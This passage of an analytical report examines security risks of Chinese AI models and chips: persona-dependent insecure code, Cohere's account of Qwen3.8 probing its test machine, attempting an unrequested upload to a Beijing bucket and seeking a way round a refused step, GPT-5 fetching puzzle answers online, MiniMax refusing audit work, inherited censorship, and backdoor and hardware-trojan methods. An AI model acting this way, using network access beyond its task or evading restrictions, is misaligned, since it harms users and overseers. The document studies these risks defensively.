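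Booz Allen Hamilton, a major technology contractor for the US government, looked for a similar effect with a different cue, the user's apparent employer. In May 2026 it ran more than 2,800 trials on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. The user appeared to work for a US defence contractor, a Chinese entity or a Russian defence contractor. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* describes the results.

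One of the tasks was to build an internal administration console, either for a generic user or for a US government agency. Qwen3-Coder produced roughly 130 per cent more vulnerabilities when the console was for the agency. MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro also did worse for the agency, by smaller margins, while Claude's code was more secure for the agency than for the generic user.

The Chinese model Kimi K2.5 was an exception to the pattern. Its code had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five models in this test, below the American model's.

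Booz Allen attributes the flaws to how the models are built, including training data that is subject to Chinese information controls. But Moonshot works under the same controls, and its Kimi model did best. The controls might still contribute, but differences between the developers must matter too.

Booz Allen does not claim to have found backdoors or deliberate insertion, and calls its results a snapshot from a single experiment. That caution seems right, because if it divided the trials evenly among five models and four kinds of user (the three personas and the neutral one), each combination would have had about 140 trials, spread over writing, auditing and modifying code. That's enough to detect a large effect but not to estimate its size precisely.

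The length of the programs could also matter. Suppose a model writes twice as much code for a government agency because it adds user roles, logs and approval screens. With the same number of flaws per line, it would produce twice as many flaws. Counting flaws per thousand lines would show whether the code was less secure line for line or only longer. Claude's code improved under the same persona, so the government version of the task doesn't necessarily lead to worse code.

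The Chinese and Russian personas may be the most informative part of the design. If Qwen3-Coder also wrote worse code for a Russian defence contractor, the problem would probably be military work in general. If it wrote worse code only for Americans, an accidental cause would be harder to believe, though still possible.

A tester could also vary the persona in small steps, for example from the US Navy to the British Navy to an invented ministry. Behavior caused by a planted trigger would often stop abruptly, while an association learned from ordinary text would be more likely to weaken gradually. The test would be easy to run but not conclusive, because many planted backdoors also respond to approximate triggers.

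Booz Allen ran the models through cloud services and from local copies. If a difference between personas also appears in a local copy, hidden instructions from a cloud provider can't be the cause.

The models also refused some work. MiniMax M2.5, for example, repeatedly declined to check the code of a US weapons system for security flaws. The flaws Booz Allen found in code the models wrote are more serious, because that code often looked correct, while customers see a refusal immediately. Qwen3-Coder is already built into several widely used programming tools, so some developers may be using code it wrote without having chosen the model.

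The company recommends that the US government block Chinese models by default in government and critical infrastructure. It sells AI evaluation services, so it could profit from the testing this policy would require. Its own result for Kimi supports testing each model, since a rule based on nationality would have excluded the best performer.

### The upload to Beijing

Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* describes the incident that looks most like spying, the attempted upload to Beijing in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026), Cohere was testing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark for agents that do a security analyst's work. The model had to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads, and it wrote in its reasoning that it would not use any tools.

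Qwen3.8 then listed the contents of a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs the machine had, read the network settings and tried to send a test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage bucket in Beijing. The request failed because the test machine had no internet connection. Constantin (2026) reports in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* that the model wrote a correct detection rule when Cohere ran the same prompt again.

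Cohere puts the rate at fewer than one in 100,000 actions. For a service that handles 10 million actions a week, the upper limit is:

10,000,000 × (1 / 100,000) = 100 attempts a week

A small company performing 5,000 actions a week would expect far fewer attempts, at most about one every 20 weeks. Over a year it would perform 260,000 actions. If the rate were at its upper limit and each action carried the same risk, the chance of at least one attempt that year would be 1 − e^(−2.6), or about 93 per cent.

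These numbers are rough. If Cohere's estimate rests on a single upload, the true rate could, by chance alone, be anywhere from about a fortieth of the measured rate to more than five times as high. The rate could also be quite different for agents that do other kinds of work. The model only attempted to send data, and that data was a placeholder rather than anyone's files. A firewall that permits only approved addresses would also have stopped the attempt on an ordinary office network.

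Cohere then tried to find out what had triggered the model's behaviour. It gave the model the beginning of the network command the model had written and sampled hundreds of completions. In 23 to 36 per cent of them, the model wrote an address from which servers on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds collect temporary access keys. Cohere interprets this as an attempt to grab credentials. But the address is standard on all three clouds, so a model trained on a lot of cloud software might well produce it simply because it is common in that code.

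When Cohere added an option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions containing a web address rose from 4 to 92 per cent. The share that included a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5 to 23 per cent, and the most common of those hosts was an Alibaba file proxy.

The critics' complaint that Cohere steered the model is easier to assess as a formula:

P(suspicious connection) = P(network command) × P(suspicious address | network command)

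The follow-up experiment measured only the last term. If about a quarter of the model's network commands went to suspicious addresses, and the overall rate was one in 100,000 actions, the model would start a network command only about once in 25,000 actions. The follow-up's percentages are therefore a poor measure of everyday risk. They could still help trace where the behavior came from, especially if someone gives an American model the same half-written commands and compares the addresses.

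The criticism doesn't explain the original upload, which Cohere maintains happened without any such help. Critics still attribute that upload to a leftover from training on Alibaba's cloud. According to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server*, developers place a model in thousands of simulated environments and reward it for finishing tasks, so it can pick up whatever routines those environments use.

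This explanation fits the details fairly well. A practice task about file storage could sensibly involve looking for a transfer program, uploading a test string and checking whether the upload worked, and a placeholder would be worthless to a spy. Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang said the company had seen its own models pick up strange behaviours in training simulators. In a separate offline test, the Qwen model tried to create a disk in memory without administrator rights and looked for a way around the restriction when the system refused. A model that has learned to finish tasks by almost any means might do that too.

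American models have also gone online in ways their testers did not intend. According to NIST, CAISI reviewed transcripts from Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, and found three cases in which GPT-5 had solved a puzzle with an answer from the internet and one in which OpenAI's o3 had. It found none for DeepSeek's R1 models or Alibaba's QwQ. Fetching an answer is much less alarming than uploading a file, but both show why an agent's network access needs limits even when nobody suspects its developer.

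After developers asked for more evidence, Cohere published the raw traces of its tests and a script for reproducing the behaviour. This was to its credit, particularly since it competes with Qwen and markets itself to governments as a supplier of "sovereign AI", as Reuters noted in a report carried by CNA. One initially sceptical researcher examined the traces and became convinced that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses, but found no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor or that the model was deliberately hiding its intent.

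The traces settled most of the argument over whether the model behaves this way. They don't show why, because they record its actions and not the training that led to them. The model may even have made up the Beijing address, and there may have been no storage bucket there to receive the file.

The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026) reports that Cohere thinks the behavior could be either a harmless remnant of training or a deliberate "call home" mechanism, and that nobody outside the lab that trained the model can tell which. This slightly overstates the problem, because outsiders could count how often the upload happens across many kinds of task, and a strong link to one kind of input would be informative.

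Alibaba could do more than anyone to resolve the matter by disclosing whether the bucket exists, who controls it and whether the company's training environments used it. Reuters first reported the story outside business hours, when Alibaba was not available for comment. Neither Cohere's post nor TechCrunch's report included a response from the company.

### A hole in the chat service

Some reports about DeepSeek concern the hosted chat service rather than the model. Adversa AI's *DeepSeek Agent Security Risks* lists a confirmed cross-site scripting flaw, which lets an attacker run code in a victim's browser. Developers know how to fix this common type of web vulnerability without retraining a model.

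Adversa AI sells security services, but it considers the possible damage modest because the chat service, in its normal setup, doesn't run programs, open the user's files or handle credentials. A company that runs the weights in its own software avoids DeepSeek's web page, but it is responsible for making its own page safe, for instance by removing any code from the model's answers before a browser displays them.

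### Has anyone found a deliberate backdoor?

Each of the main tests has a likelier explanation than a planted backdoor:

| Test | What the testers ran | Most likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 2025 (NIST) | Local weights, against four American models | Weak resistance to misuse |
| GLM-5.2, 2026 (NIST) | Local weights, against open Chinese and closed American models | Weak resistance to some misuse |
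| Kimi K3, 2026 (NIST) | The model before its planned open release | Weak resistance to misuse |
| Booz Allen, 2026 (Help Net Security) | Cloud services and local copies, with one American model | Probably an accidental habit |
| Qwen upload, 2026 (Cohere) | The model in a sealed test environment | Probably an accidental habit |
| DeepSeek's chat service (Adversa AI) | The hosted service | A poorly secured app |

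Only the two entries marked "probably" are worth debating. A tester trying to show that either was deliberate would look for a trigger that reliably switches the behaviour on, and for behaviour too specific to have come from ordinary training. Evidence that someone planted the behaviour, such as poisoned training data or an insider's account, would be stronger.

The US government persona in Booz Allen's experiment could be a backdoor trigger. But it increased the number of flaws in code that already had some, whereas the backdoors that researchers plant usually turn a behaviour from almost absent to frequent. An attacker might prefer the subtler effect because a few extra mistakes are easy to deny. This is a possibility rather than a finding, but it is a reason to repeat the experiment with more trials.

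The Qwen upload looks suspicious but has no known trigger. The same prompt produced the upload once and a good answer when it was run again. The upload would be a poor espionage tool because it almost never happens, contains nothing of value and would be easy to trace to Alibaba. It could conceivably be a signal revealing where the model is running, which is roughly what "call home" means. The researchers who examined the evidence thought a training accident was more likely, and they are probably right, based on what Cohere has published.

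The lack of a confirmed backdoor is some evidence against a crude one, such as one that fires often or sends real files to a fixed address. Thousands of engineering teams run open-weight models, and many of those teams use a Chinese one, so a crude backdoor would have had many chances to come to light. The US government, its contractors and Alibaba's competitors also have strong reasons to announce any backdoor they find, and neither Booz Allen nor Cohere claimed to have found one.

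This evidence does much less to rule out a backdoor that a competent designer has given a rare trigger, since ordinary tests would probably miss it. None of these studies was a systematic search for such a trigger. CAISI measured how models respond to known and newly devised attacks, Booz Allen tried a few personas, and Cohere came across the upload while testing something else.

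## Do political restrictions and other habits pass to derived models?

Some of the political habits of Chinese models pass to the models that other companies build on them, but how much passes varies widely. These habits provide the best real-world evidence on inheritance. Researchers have to plant the backdoors they study, but the political restrictions are already there, and China openly states in its rules what they should achieve. Anyone can ask a base model and its descendants the same questions and see which restrictions remain.

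Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) chose Chinese models for a similar reason. They study ways to detect when a model gives false answers. Earlier researchers had tested such methods on models specially trained to lie, but Alibaba's Qwen3 models often give false answers about the Tiananmen protests and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong without researchers training them to.

### What the rules ask for

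Since August 2023, AI services offered to the public in China have had to uphold "socialist core values" and avoid content that damages the country's image or undermines its unity. *Exporting Ideologies via AI?* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) describes the pass marks added by technical requirements published in 2024. A service must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it is meant to reject, and no more than 5 per cent of a set it is meant to answer. A model that meets both requirements is a little like one with a backdoor whose trigger has been published, since it has to behave normally until a sensitive subject comes up.

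The rules cover services, so a developer could comply by filtering its website and leaving the model's weights alone. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari et al., 2025) found that DeepSeek R1's restrictions are in its weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets them too, whereas Alibaba's QwQ is restricted mostly on the company's website. The study collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 refused or answered with an official-sounding statement, excluding any that American models treated as harmful. A downloaded copy of QwQ clearly refused only 13 of them, while the website version was much stricter.

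### Four Japanese models

Ito and Takaguchi counted 19 open models that six companies in Japan had built on Qwen or DeepSeek. They tested four of these, all based on Qwen, along with 17 Chinese models and four versions of Meta's Llama. Their 300 questions came from a practice exam published by a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University, and dealt with overthrowing the state, harming its security or image, and splitting the country. They asked the questions in Chinese and searched the answers for stock phrases such as "I cannot answer" and "as an AI language model".

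The Chinese models refused or hedged on 40.7 per cent of the questions, the Japanese ones on 11.7 per cent and the Llama models on 5.8 per cent. Rates varied widely within the Japanese and Llama groups. Two of the Japanese models never refused or hedged, while the other two did so on 11 and 35.7 per cent of the questions. Nearly all of the Llama average comes from Llama 2 13B, which refused or hedged on 21.3 per cent, a higher rate than three of the four Japanese models.

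Ito and Takaguchi withheld the Japanese models' names, so readers can't match each model with its base and calculate exactly how much of its base's rate it kept. A rough range is possible for the highest scorer, at 35.7 per cent. Japanese companies have built on both the original Qwen 14B, which scored 64.7 per cent, and Qwen2.5 32B, which scored 44.7 per cent. The model kept about 55 per cent of its base's rate if it came from the former, or about 80 per cent if it came from the latter.

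A model may refuse a question for reasons that aren't political. One question asks how to use false information to stir up support for Uyghur independence, and a model with no Chinese ancestry might decline to spread false information about anything. The keyword search also misses a model that recites Beijing's position without apologising. The wording of the answers is therefore better evidence than the number of refusals counted. One Japanese model called Taiwan an inseparable part of China and cited the Chinese constitution, an answer its Japanese developer is unlikely to have taught it.

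The zeros are encouraging, and Ito and Takaguchi read individual answers and confirmed that two of the models had lost much of their political character. But all four had received further training on Japanese text, so that training alone can't explain why only two changed. A model can also score zero because nobody trained it to refuse anything, which is probably why the first Llama models scored so low. And because the questions were in Chinese, the results are better evidence of what remains in the weights than of what a Japanese customer would see.

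### Tests in the users' own languages

Colville, Yang and colleagues wrote *Guided Intelligence* for the China Media Project, a research group, with funding from the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency. They tested models from ten companies, some Chinese and some building on Chinese base models, in the languages the companies' customers use. The questions covered subjects such as Xinjiang, Taiwan, religious freedom and China's reputation. They classed short, firm answers full of official slogans as "hard propaganda", and ordinary-looking answers that played down criticism as "soft propaganda". If they had reasonable doubt about a first answer, they asked the question three times.

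One of the models was Abeja's 7-billion-parameter Japanese model, built on Qwen2.5. When the researchers asked it in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, it listed the allegations alongside Beijing's denials. One answer described the model as developed by Alibaba Cloud and inclined to support the Chinese government's position. The model acknowledged Japan's control of the Senkaku Islands when the question used only their Japanese name. When the researchers added the Chinese name, Diaoyu, it answered that the islands had belonged to China since ancient times.

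A version of Singapore's SEA-LION built on Qwen3 repeated propaganda in some languages but not others. An English-speaking tester could therefore approve a model that gives slanted answers in other languages.

NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot built on DeepSeek V3, gave a balanced answer to a question about the history of Taiwan "as its own country". When the researchers mistyped "its" as "it's", the chatbot declared Taiwan an inalienable part of China. Colville and colleagues think typos make the model fall back on its base training, in which case the apostrophe acted as an unintended trigger. This is only one example, though, and NurAI is a closed service that DeepSeek's own staff helped build, so it is a poor stand-in for a model that a company fine-tunes on its own.

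Some restrictions may come from the developer of the derived model. K2 Think, the Emirati model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, described reports of abuse in UAE-run prisons in Yemen when asked in English, but called the same information unreliable when asked in Arabic. The Arabic answer favors the UAE government, and Alibaba had little reason to train Qwen2.5 to give it.

Colville and colleagues conclude that none of the ten companies' models was completely free of Chinese "information guidance". That standard is demanding, and without rates it groups a model that gives one slanted answer with one that gives them constantly. The report is good evidence that developers often fail to remove all of this guidance, but it can't show how much they removed.

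One of its methods also leads the model towards the answer. The researchers wrote the opening of Qwen3's private reasoning, which began a list of what it must remember when discussing China, and let the model finish the list. The model added that it should stay positive and avoid criticism. A language model will continue almost any list, so these items are not necessarily rules that Alibaba taught it.

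Sarah Cook, an independent researcher writing for CEPA, a think tank that studies European policy, calls these lists "internal directives", a stronger claim than the method can support. But she also reports that when the subject was the United States, the same model's list contained instructions to be neutral and objective. This contrast suggests that Qwen3 does treat China differently, even if it made up the wording of the rules.

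Cook takes the Swedish-funded results as proof that Chinese base models carry content controls into the products built on them, often without the developers realising, and that retraining only partly removes the controls. Both conclusions seem fair. She also warns of "future activation for influence operations", including around elections, but nothing in the tests supports that. The tests showed habits that appear when someone asks about certain subjects, and no sign of dormant behaviour that a signal could trigger.

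### Retraining R1

The best-known attempt to remove the restrictions is R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek R1 that the American AI search company Perplexity released in 2025. Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and trained the model on 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, the retraining did not make the model worse overall.

Naseh and colleagues gave R1 1776, a retrained version of R1, all 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored, and it censored none of them.

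R1 1776's answers were not always accurate, though. Naseh and colleagues found a way to make the original R1 respond, then compared its answers with 600 of R1 1776's. Two OpenAI models, acting as judges, preferred R1's facts in 58 and 62.5 per cent of cases. R1 1776 had, for example, wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader of the 1989 protests. AI judges make mistakes, and the researchers were comparing Perplexity's method with their own. Still, a model that has learned to answer every question about China may invent some of the answers.

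Many users compress a model by quantization, which stores each weight with less precision so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager et al., 2025) found that quantization brought censorship back in a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. This version resisted censorship at full precision but, according to the paper's project page, refused sensitive topics again after compression to 8 bits per weight. It is unknown whether the same thing happens to the full-size R1 1776.

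*The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing* speculates that the censorship returned because the retraining was too delicate to survive rounding. Eight bits allow 256 values. If the weights in some part of the model run from −1 to 1, neighbouring values are 2/255, or about 0.0078, apart. If retraining moved a weight by 0.001, there is about an 87 per cent chance that it rounds to the same value as it would have without the retraining. Many small corrections could disappear this way, while the large weights that hold the original behaviour barely change. Nobody has confirmed this explanation, but developers should still test the compressed model that customers will use as well as the original.

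It is also unclear how well the retraining works in other languages. Naseh and colleagues tested R1 1776 only in English. They translated the same prompts for the original R1, which censored 99.6 per cent of them in Chinese, 81 per cent in Korean and 61 per cent in Farsi. Some decline from English is to be expected, because they had chosen prompts that R1 censored in English. But the strength of the censorship clearly varies by language, and the effectiveness of a fix might too.

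### Habits that travel through training data

Habits can also pass to a model through distillation. DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples to distil R1 into six smaller models, four built on Qwen and two on Llama. A buyer who compared only the weights would call the Llama versions American because of their base, even though DeepSeek trained them on Chinese data.

Very little of R1's censorship came through in Naseh and colleagues' test:

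| Model | Base | Share of the 10,030 prompts censored |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 100% (the prompts were chosen for this) |
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | 13.4% |
| R1 distilled into Qwen, four sizes | Qwen | 0.26 to 0.30% |
| R1 distilled into Llama, 8B | Llama | 0.25% |
| R1 distilled into Llama, 70B | Llama | 0.15% |

The Qwen and Llama versions scored almost the same, so the base model's country of origin made little difference here. The content of the training samples probably mattered more. Naseh and colleagues tested this by distilling a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples plus a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With 10 censored answers added, the new model censored 82 per cent of a separate set of Taiwan questions. With 30, it censored 95.5 per cent, and its scores in mathematics and science were largely unaffected. DeepSeek's 800,000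 samples must therefore have contained few such answers, or the other samples outweighed them.

The censorship also spread to other Chinese political topics, and the model began to skip its reasoning on some unrelated science questions. A developer who adds a few slanted examples, or misses them in a large dataset, can change how the model behaves on subjects those examples don't cover.

A derived model that rarely censors may still have inherited some restrictions. Rager and colleagues found signs of censorship training in the 70-billion-parameter Llama version, the same model that censored only 0.15 per cent of Naseh's prompts. The results are compatible because Rager's team searched for topics the model would refuse, while Naseh's team counted how often it refused. *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025) gave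 the 8-billion-parameter Llama version a bias score of 0.262, much closer to Claude Opus (0.238) than to R1 (0.359). The study didn't test an ordinary Llama, so its results can't show how much of the bias came from DeepSeek.

A habit can even pass through data that has no visible connection to it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, but only if it had started from the same base model as the teacher. This is probably because two copies of one model store a preference in the same weights, so training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers moves its weights in the same direction as the teacher's.

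Two tests are reassuring for anyone who distils a Chinese model into an American one. In *Show HN*, a post on the programmers' forum Hacker News, developers report that they distilled DeepSeek into OpenAI's gpt-oss without transferring the censorship. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes a more careful test by CTGT, which makes distilled models. CTGT compared Chinese models with the models distilled from them on 152 pairs of prompts. Each pair had one prompt about China and a similar one that wasn't, so that a distilled model's general caution would not be mistaken for censorship. Both groups were testing their own models, and neither result rules out habits that the prompts didn't cover.

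Two models have "the same base" only if they started from the same weights, so sharing a brand is not enough. Abeja distilled its 32-billion-parameter model into a smaller Qwen with different starting weights, so traits probably could not pass by the hidden route. They could still pass by the ordinary route, because the larger model's answers could include political statements for the smaller one to copy. A developer can find and filter out those statements by reading the data, but filtering would not help against the hidden route, because the data shows no visible sign of the trait.

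### From political habits to backdoors

Unlike the planted-backdoor experiments, these studies show that effects of the original training can outlast a new owner's training in products that companies have released. The political habits also show that something the Chinese state demands can end up in downloadable weights, though it doesn't always, since QwQ refused almost nothing once it was off Alibaba's website. But a published rule that every developer must follow is quite different from a secret order to sabotage one model.

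A figure such as 35.7 per cent should not be used to estimate how often a backdoor survives, because political habits and backdoors may fade at different rates. Ordinary text often mentions political subjects. If a developer trains a Qwen model on Japanese news, some of the articles will contradict what Alibaba taught it about Taiwan or the Senkaku Islands, and training on them will tend to weaken the habit. The same text is unlikely to contain a backdoor's rare trigger, so the backdoor could last longer. On the other hand, Chinese developers have probably reinforced the political behaviour with many examples, because their models must pass the state's tests. A backdoor planted with a few hundred examples might be weaker at first and fade sooner.

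Political habits are also much easier to find and remove than backdoors. Perplexity could write 40,000 training prompts because it knew which topics to cover, while a developer who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger doesn't know what prompts to write. The habits matter for security mainly if they affect other work. CrowdStrike reported such an effect in R1, which wrote less secure code when prompts were politically sensitive. A derived model could also inherit that side effect, and a company that tests only the model's answers about Tiananmen would miss it.

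Better figures on political inheritance would be easy to get. Alibaba publishes Qwen3.6-27B and AI Singapore publishes the SEA-LION model built on it, so a researcher could put the same questions to both, in several languages and with and without compression. This would show what share of the political restrictions is retained in one well-documented lineage, a figure that neither the Japanese nor the Swedish-funded study provides.

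## Can a rival's chips carry similar risks?

A chip can change what a model does without altering the model's file, and researchers have built a working example. Building such a chip takes more effort than planting a backdoor in the weights. Hardware problems are more likely to arise from the low-level software that comes with the chips, and from the supplier's control over updates and spare parts.

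### Altered circuits

A hardware trojan is a hidden change to a chip's circuits. In *Evil from Within* (2023), Warnecke, Speith and colleagues added one to the American company Xilinx's commercial design for an AI accelerator, a chip specialised for the calculations models need. The accelerator ran a small model that recognises traffic signs. When a trigger pattern covered about a sixteenth of the picture, the model mistook a stop sign for a right-of-way sign.

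An accelerator can't hold a whole model at once, so the computer streams the weights to it in pieces. The trojan detected 30 particular weights and replaced them with other values just before the calculation. The model's file never changed, so neither a checksum nor any scan of its weights would have found anything wrong. The trojan made the circuit 0.24 per cent larger and did not slow it down.

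The attacker needs access twice. First, someone who designs the chip, supplies part of the design or manufactures it has to add the circuitry, usually before the target model exists. Later, someone has to obtain the finished model, work out which weights to change and load the new values into the chip. Warnecke and colleagues think states and multinational companies could do this. They probably could, but publishing a poisoned model and waiting for downloads is much less work, so a trojan of this kind suits an attack on one valuable target.

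It is also unclear whether the method would work on a large language model. The 30 weights were 0.069 per cent of the total, so the model had only about 43,500. The same share of DeepSeek V3 would be over 460 million weights, far too many to store in a hidden circuit. A large model might need a much smaller share, but the traffic-sign experiment doesn't show whether it would.

*HAMLOCK* (2025) avoids the storage problem by splitting the backdoor between the model and the chip. A few of the model's units react very strongly to the trigger. One hidden circuit in the chip detects that reaction, and another forces the wrong answer. On any other chip the model gives normal answers, so a buyer who tested it on a different machine would approve it. The attacker has to tamper with both the model and the chip, which is easiest when the customer gets both from the same country.

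A laboratory can look for altered circuits by grinding a chip down layer by layer, photographing each layer with an electron microscope and comparing the pictures with the design. Researchers from Bochum and elsewhere tried this on four chips from successive manufacturing generations (90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres), according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Hardware Trojan Detection Case Study Based On 4 Different ICs*. One team made small changes to the layouts and another looked for them. The second team missed some changes on the chips with the smallest features, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, and leading AI chips are several generations newer, with even smaller features.

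The comparison requires expert staff, advanced equipment and the files originally sent to the factory, according to the study's abstract, published by IACR (2022), a cryptography association. Someone who buys finished chips from Huawei or Nvidia doesn't have those files. If the designer planted the trojan, the files would contain it too, so the chip would match them. A buyer who compares a derived model with a poisoned base model has the same problem.

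Testers can also compare a chip's power use or timing with that of a clean chip. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) puts the smallest trojan such methods can detect at between 1/1,000 and 1/10,000 of the chip's size. In theory, they would catch the trojan in the Xilinx design, which was about 1/400 of the circuit. On a chip with 100 billion transistors, though, even 1/10,000 is 10 million transistors, so a large trojan could still go undetected. The estimate is also over ten years old, and the method needs a clean chip, which nobody outside the company has if the designer is the attacker.

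### Firmware and remote management

Firmware is software stored in a device that runs before the operating system starts. The chip's maker, the server's maker or an intruder with a stolen signing key could add malicious code to it, and that code could copy or change prompts and weights as they pass through. Firmware is easier to inspect than circuits, because researchers can extract it, take it apart and compare it with the official version. A valid digital signature shows only that someone signed the code with the maker's key, so it doesn't protect against a malicious maker or an intruder who has stolen the key.

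Most servers also contain a management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart or reinstall the machine from elsewhere, even when its main processor is off. Anyone who takes over the controller can shut down the server or replace its software, regardless of who made its AI chips. AMI, an American company, supplies controller software to several server makers. In 2025 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, added a login bypass in that software to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Owners can reduce this risk by keeping the controllers on a separate network with no internet connection and watching for unexpected traffic.

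Some weaknesses are accidents of physics, such as when heavy use of one row of cells in densely packed memory flips bits in the next. *CacheTrap* (2025) reproduced this effect on an Nvidia A6000 and used it to attack Llama 3.1 8B. Flipping one bit in the model's working memory, at any of several positions, made the attack succeed at least 98 per cent of the time without changing the weights. Warnecke and colleagues had called earlier attacks of this type unreliable, with a single flip sometimes taking days, so *CacheTrap* suggests that they are improving.

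People who handle the machines can also be a threat. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) describes an attack in which someone with physical access to a GPU copies an entire model by reading the unencrypted traffic to the chip. A company that rents computing power abroad has reason to worry about this even if every component comes from an ally.

### Drivers and spare parts

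A supplier can hurt its customers by ending support, even if its chips have no hidden functions. A chip needs a driver, the software that lets an operating system use it. If the supplier stops updating the driver, existing machines keep running, but security holes stay open and newer models may not work. Customers also need replacements when chips fail. The supplier's government can impose a cutoff on both the supplier and its customers. The US government blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again that July.

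This dependence is visible in the contracts and the stock of spares, so no laboratory test is needed to find it. It is greater for chips than for open weights, because chips eventually fail, while a downloaded copy of Qwen will work for as long as its owner has something to run it on.

### Can weights inherit anything from the training chip?

When a company trains a model on a rival's chips and then runs it on other chips, only the weights carry over. A trojan in the training chips could affect the model afterwards only if it had changed the weights during training. The result would be an ordinary backdoor in the model, which might survive fine-tuning and escape detection.

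*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* lists backdoor insertion among the things a trojan in a GPU could do. But the trojans in *Evil from Within* and *HAMLOCK* act while a finished model is running, so neither experiment shows a chip planting a backdoor that stays in the model when it moves to other hardware. That looks much harder, because the trojan in the Xilinx design was built to detect specific weights supplied in advance, and training changes the weights at every step. The chip also processes only fragments of the model, without information about what they are for. A hostile developer could plant a backdoor far more easily by slipping a few hundred documents into the training data.

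The nearest demonstration is an attack by a model's supplier that works on unmodified chips. Different GPUs round numbers slightly differently, and *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can use this to make a model give different answers to the same input on different GPUs. Suppose a model approves a loan when its score is above 0.5. If the attacker adjusts the weights so that one application scores almost exactly 0.5, rounding might give 0.5000001 on one GPU and 0.4999999 on another, so the loan would be approved only on the first. Buyers should therefore test a model on the kind of chip they will use, wherever the chip comes from.

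A developer that distrusts its training chips can repeat a random sample of training steps on chips from another manufacturer and compare the results. If a trojan had corrupted 1 per cent of the steps, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. The corruption would have to be larger than the normal rounding differences to be noticeable. Someone who downloads a finished open-weight model can't do this check without the training data.

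### Huawei's Ascend chips

Ascend is Huawei's line of AI accelerators and one of the main Chinese alternatives to Nvidia. *Evil from Within* demonstrated its tampering, and *CacheTrap* its memory attack, on American designs, so they show what is possible on accelerators generally but provide no evidence about Ascend itself. In May 2025, the US Commerce Department warned companies that using Ascend chips could breach American export controls. This is a legal risk for buyers and is unrelated to whether the chips contain a hidden function.

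The security case against Ascend therefore has to start from China's National Intelligence Law, as it does for models. The law matters more for chips than for downloaded weights because Huawei keeps supplying firmware and drivers after a sale, and the government could demand a change to them years later. An allied buyer could have its own engineers examine each update before installing it, but the delay would leave known vulnerabilities unpatched for longer.

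### The H20 dispute

In 2025 the Chinese government made the same kind of accusation about American chips. On 31 July its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with US export limits (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). The regulator claimed that unnamed American experts had described Nvidia's technology for tracking and remotely disabling chips as mature. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoor that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

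The regulator's statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), identifies no particular flaw, but its concern has a basis in real US proposals. In May 2025, Republican Congressman Bill Huizenga and Democratic Congressman Bill Foster introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require security mechanisms on exported AI chips to detect smuggling. A week before the summons, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan also recommended location checks.

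The Action Plan refers to "new and existing location verification features", so Chinese officials had some reason to ask which tracking functions the chips already had, even though a proposal to add one might suggest they had none. The wording isn't evidence of a remote shutdown function.

Beijing also had a commercial reason to raise doubts. Ten days before the summons, its Ministry of State Security had suggested using Chinese-designed chips for the most confidential work. *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that by August, officials were discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government purposes. A summons isn't a penalty under Chinese law, but it can be a first step toward one. In 2023, a formal security review of the American memory maker Micron took less than two months and forced some operators of critical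 infrastructure to drop its products.

The reasoning is very similar to the US government's reasoning about Chinese models. Nvidia's denial may well be true, but a Chinese buyer can't verify it, just as an American buyer couldn't verify the same denial from Huawei.

### Tracking without a kill switch

The Chip Security Act was close to passing but not yet law in early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress still had to pass.

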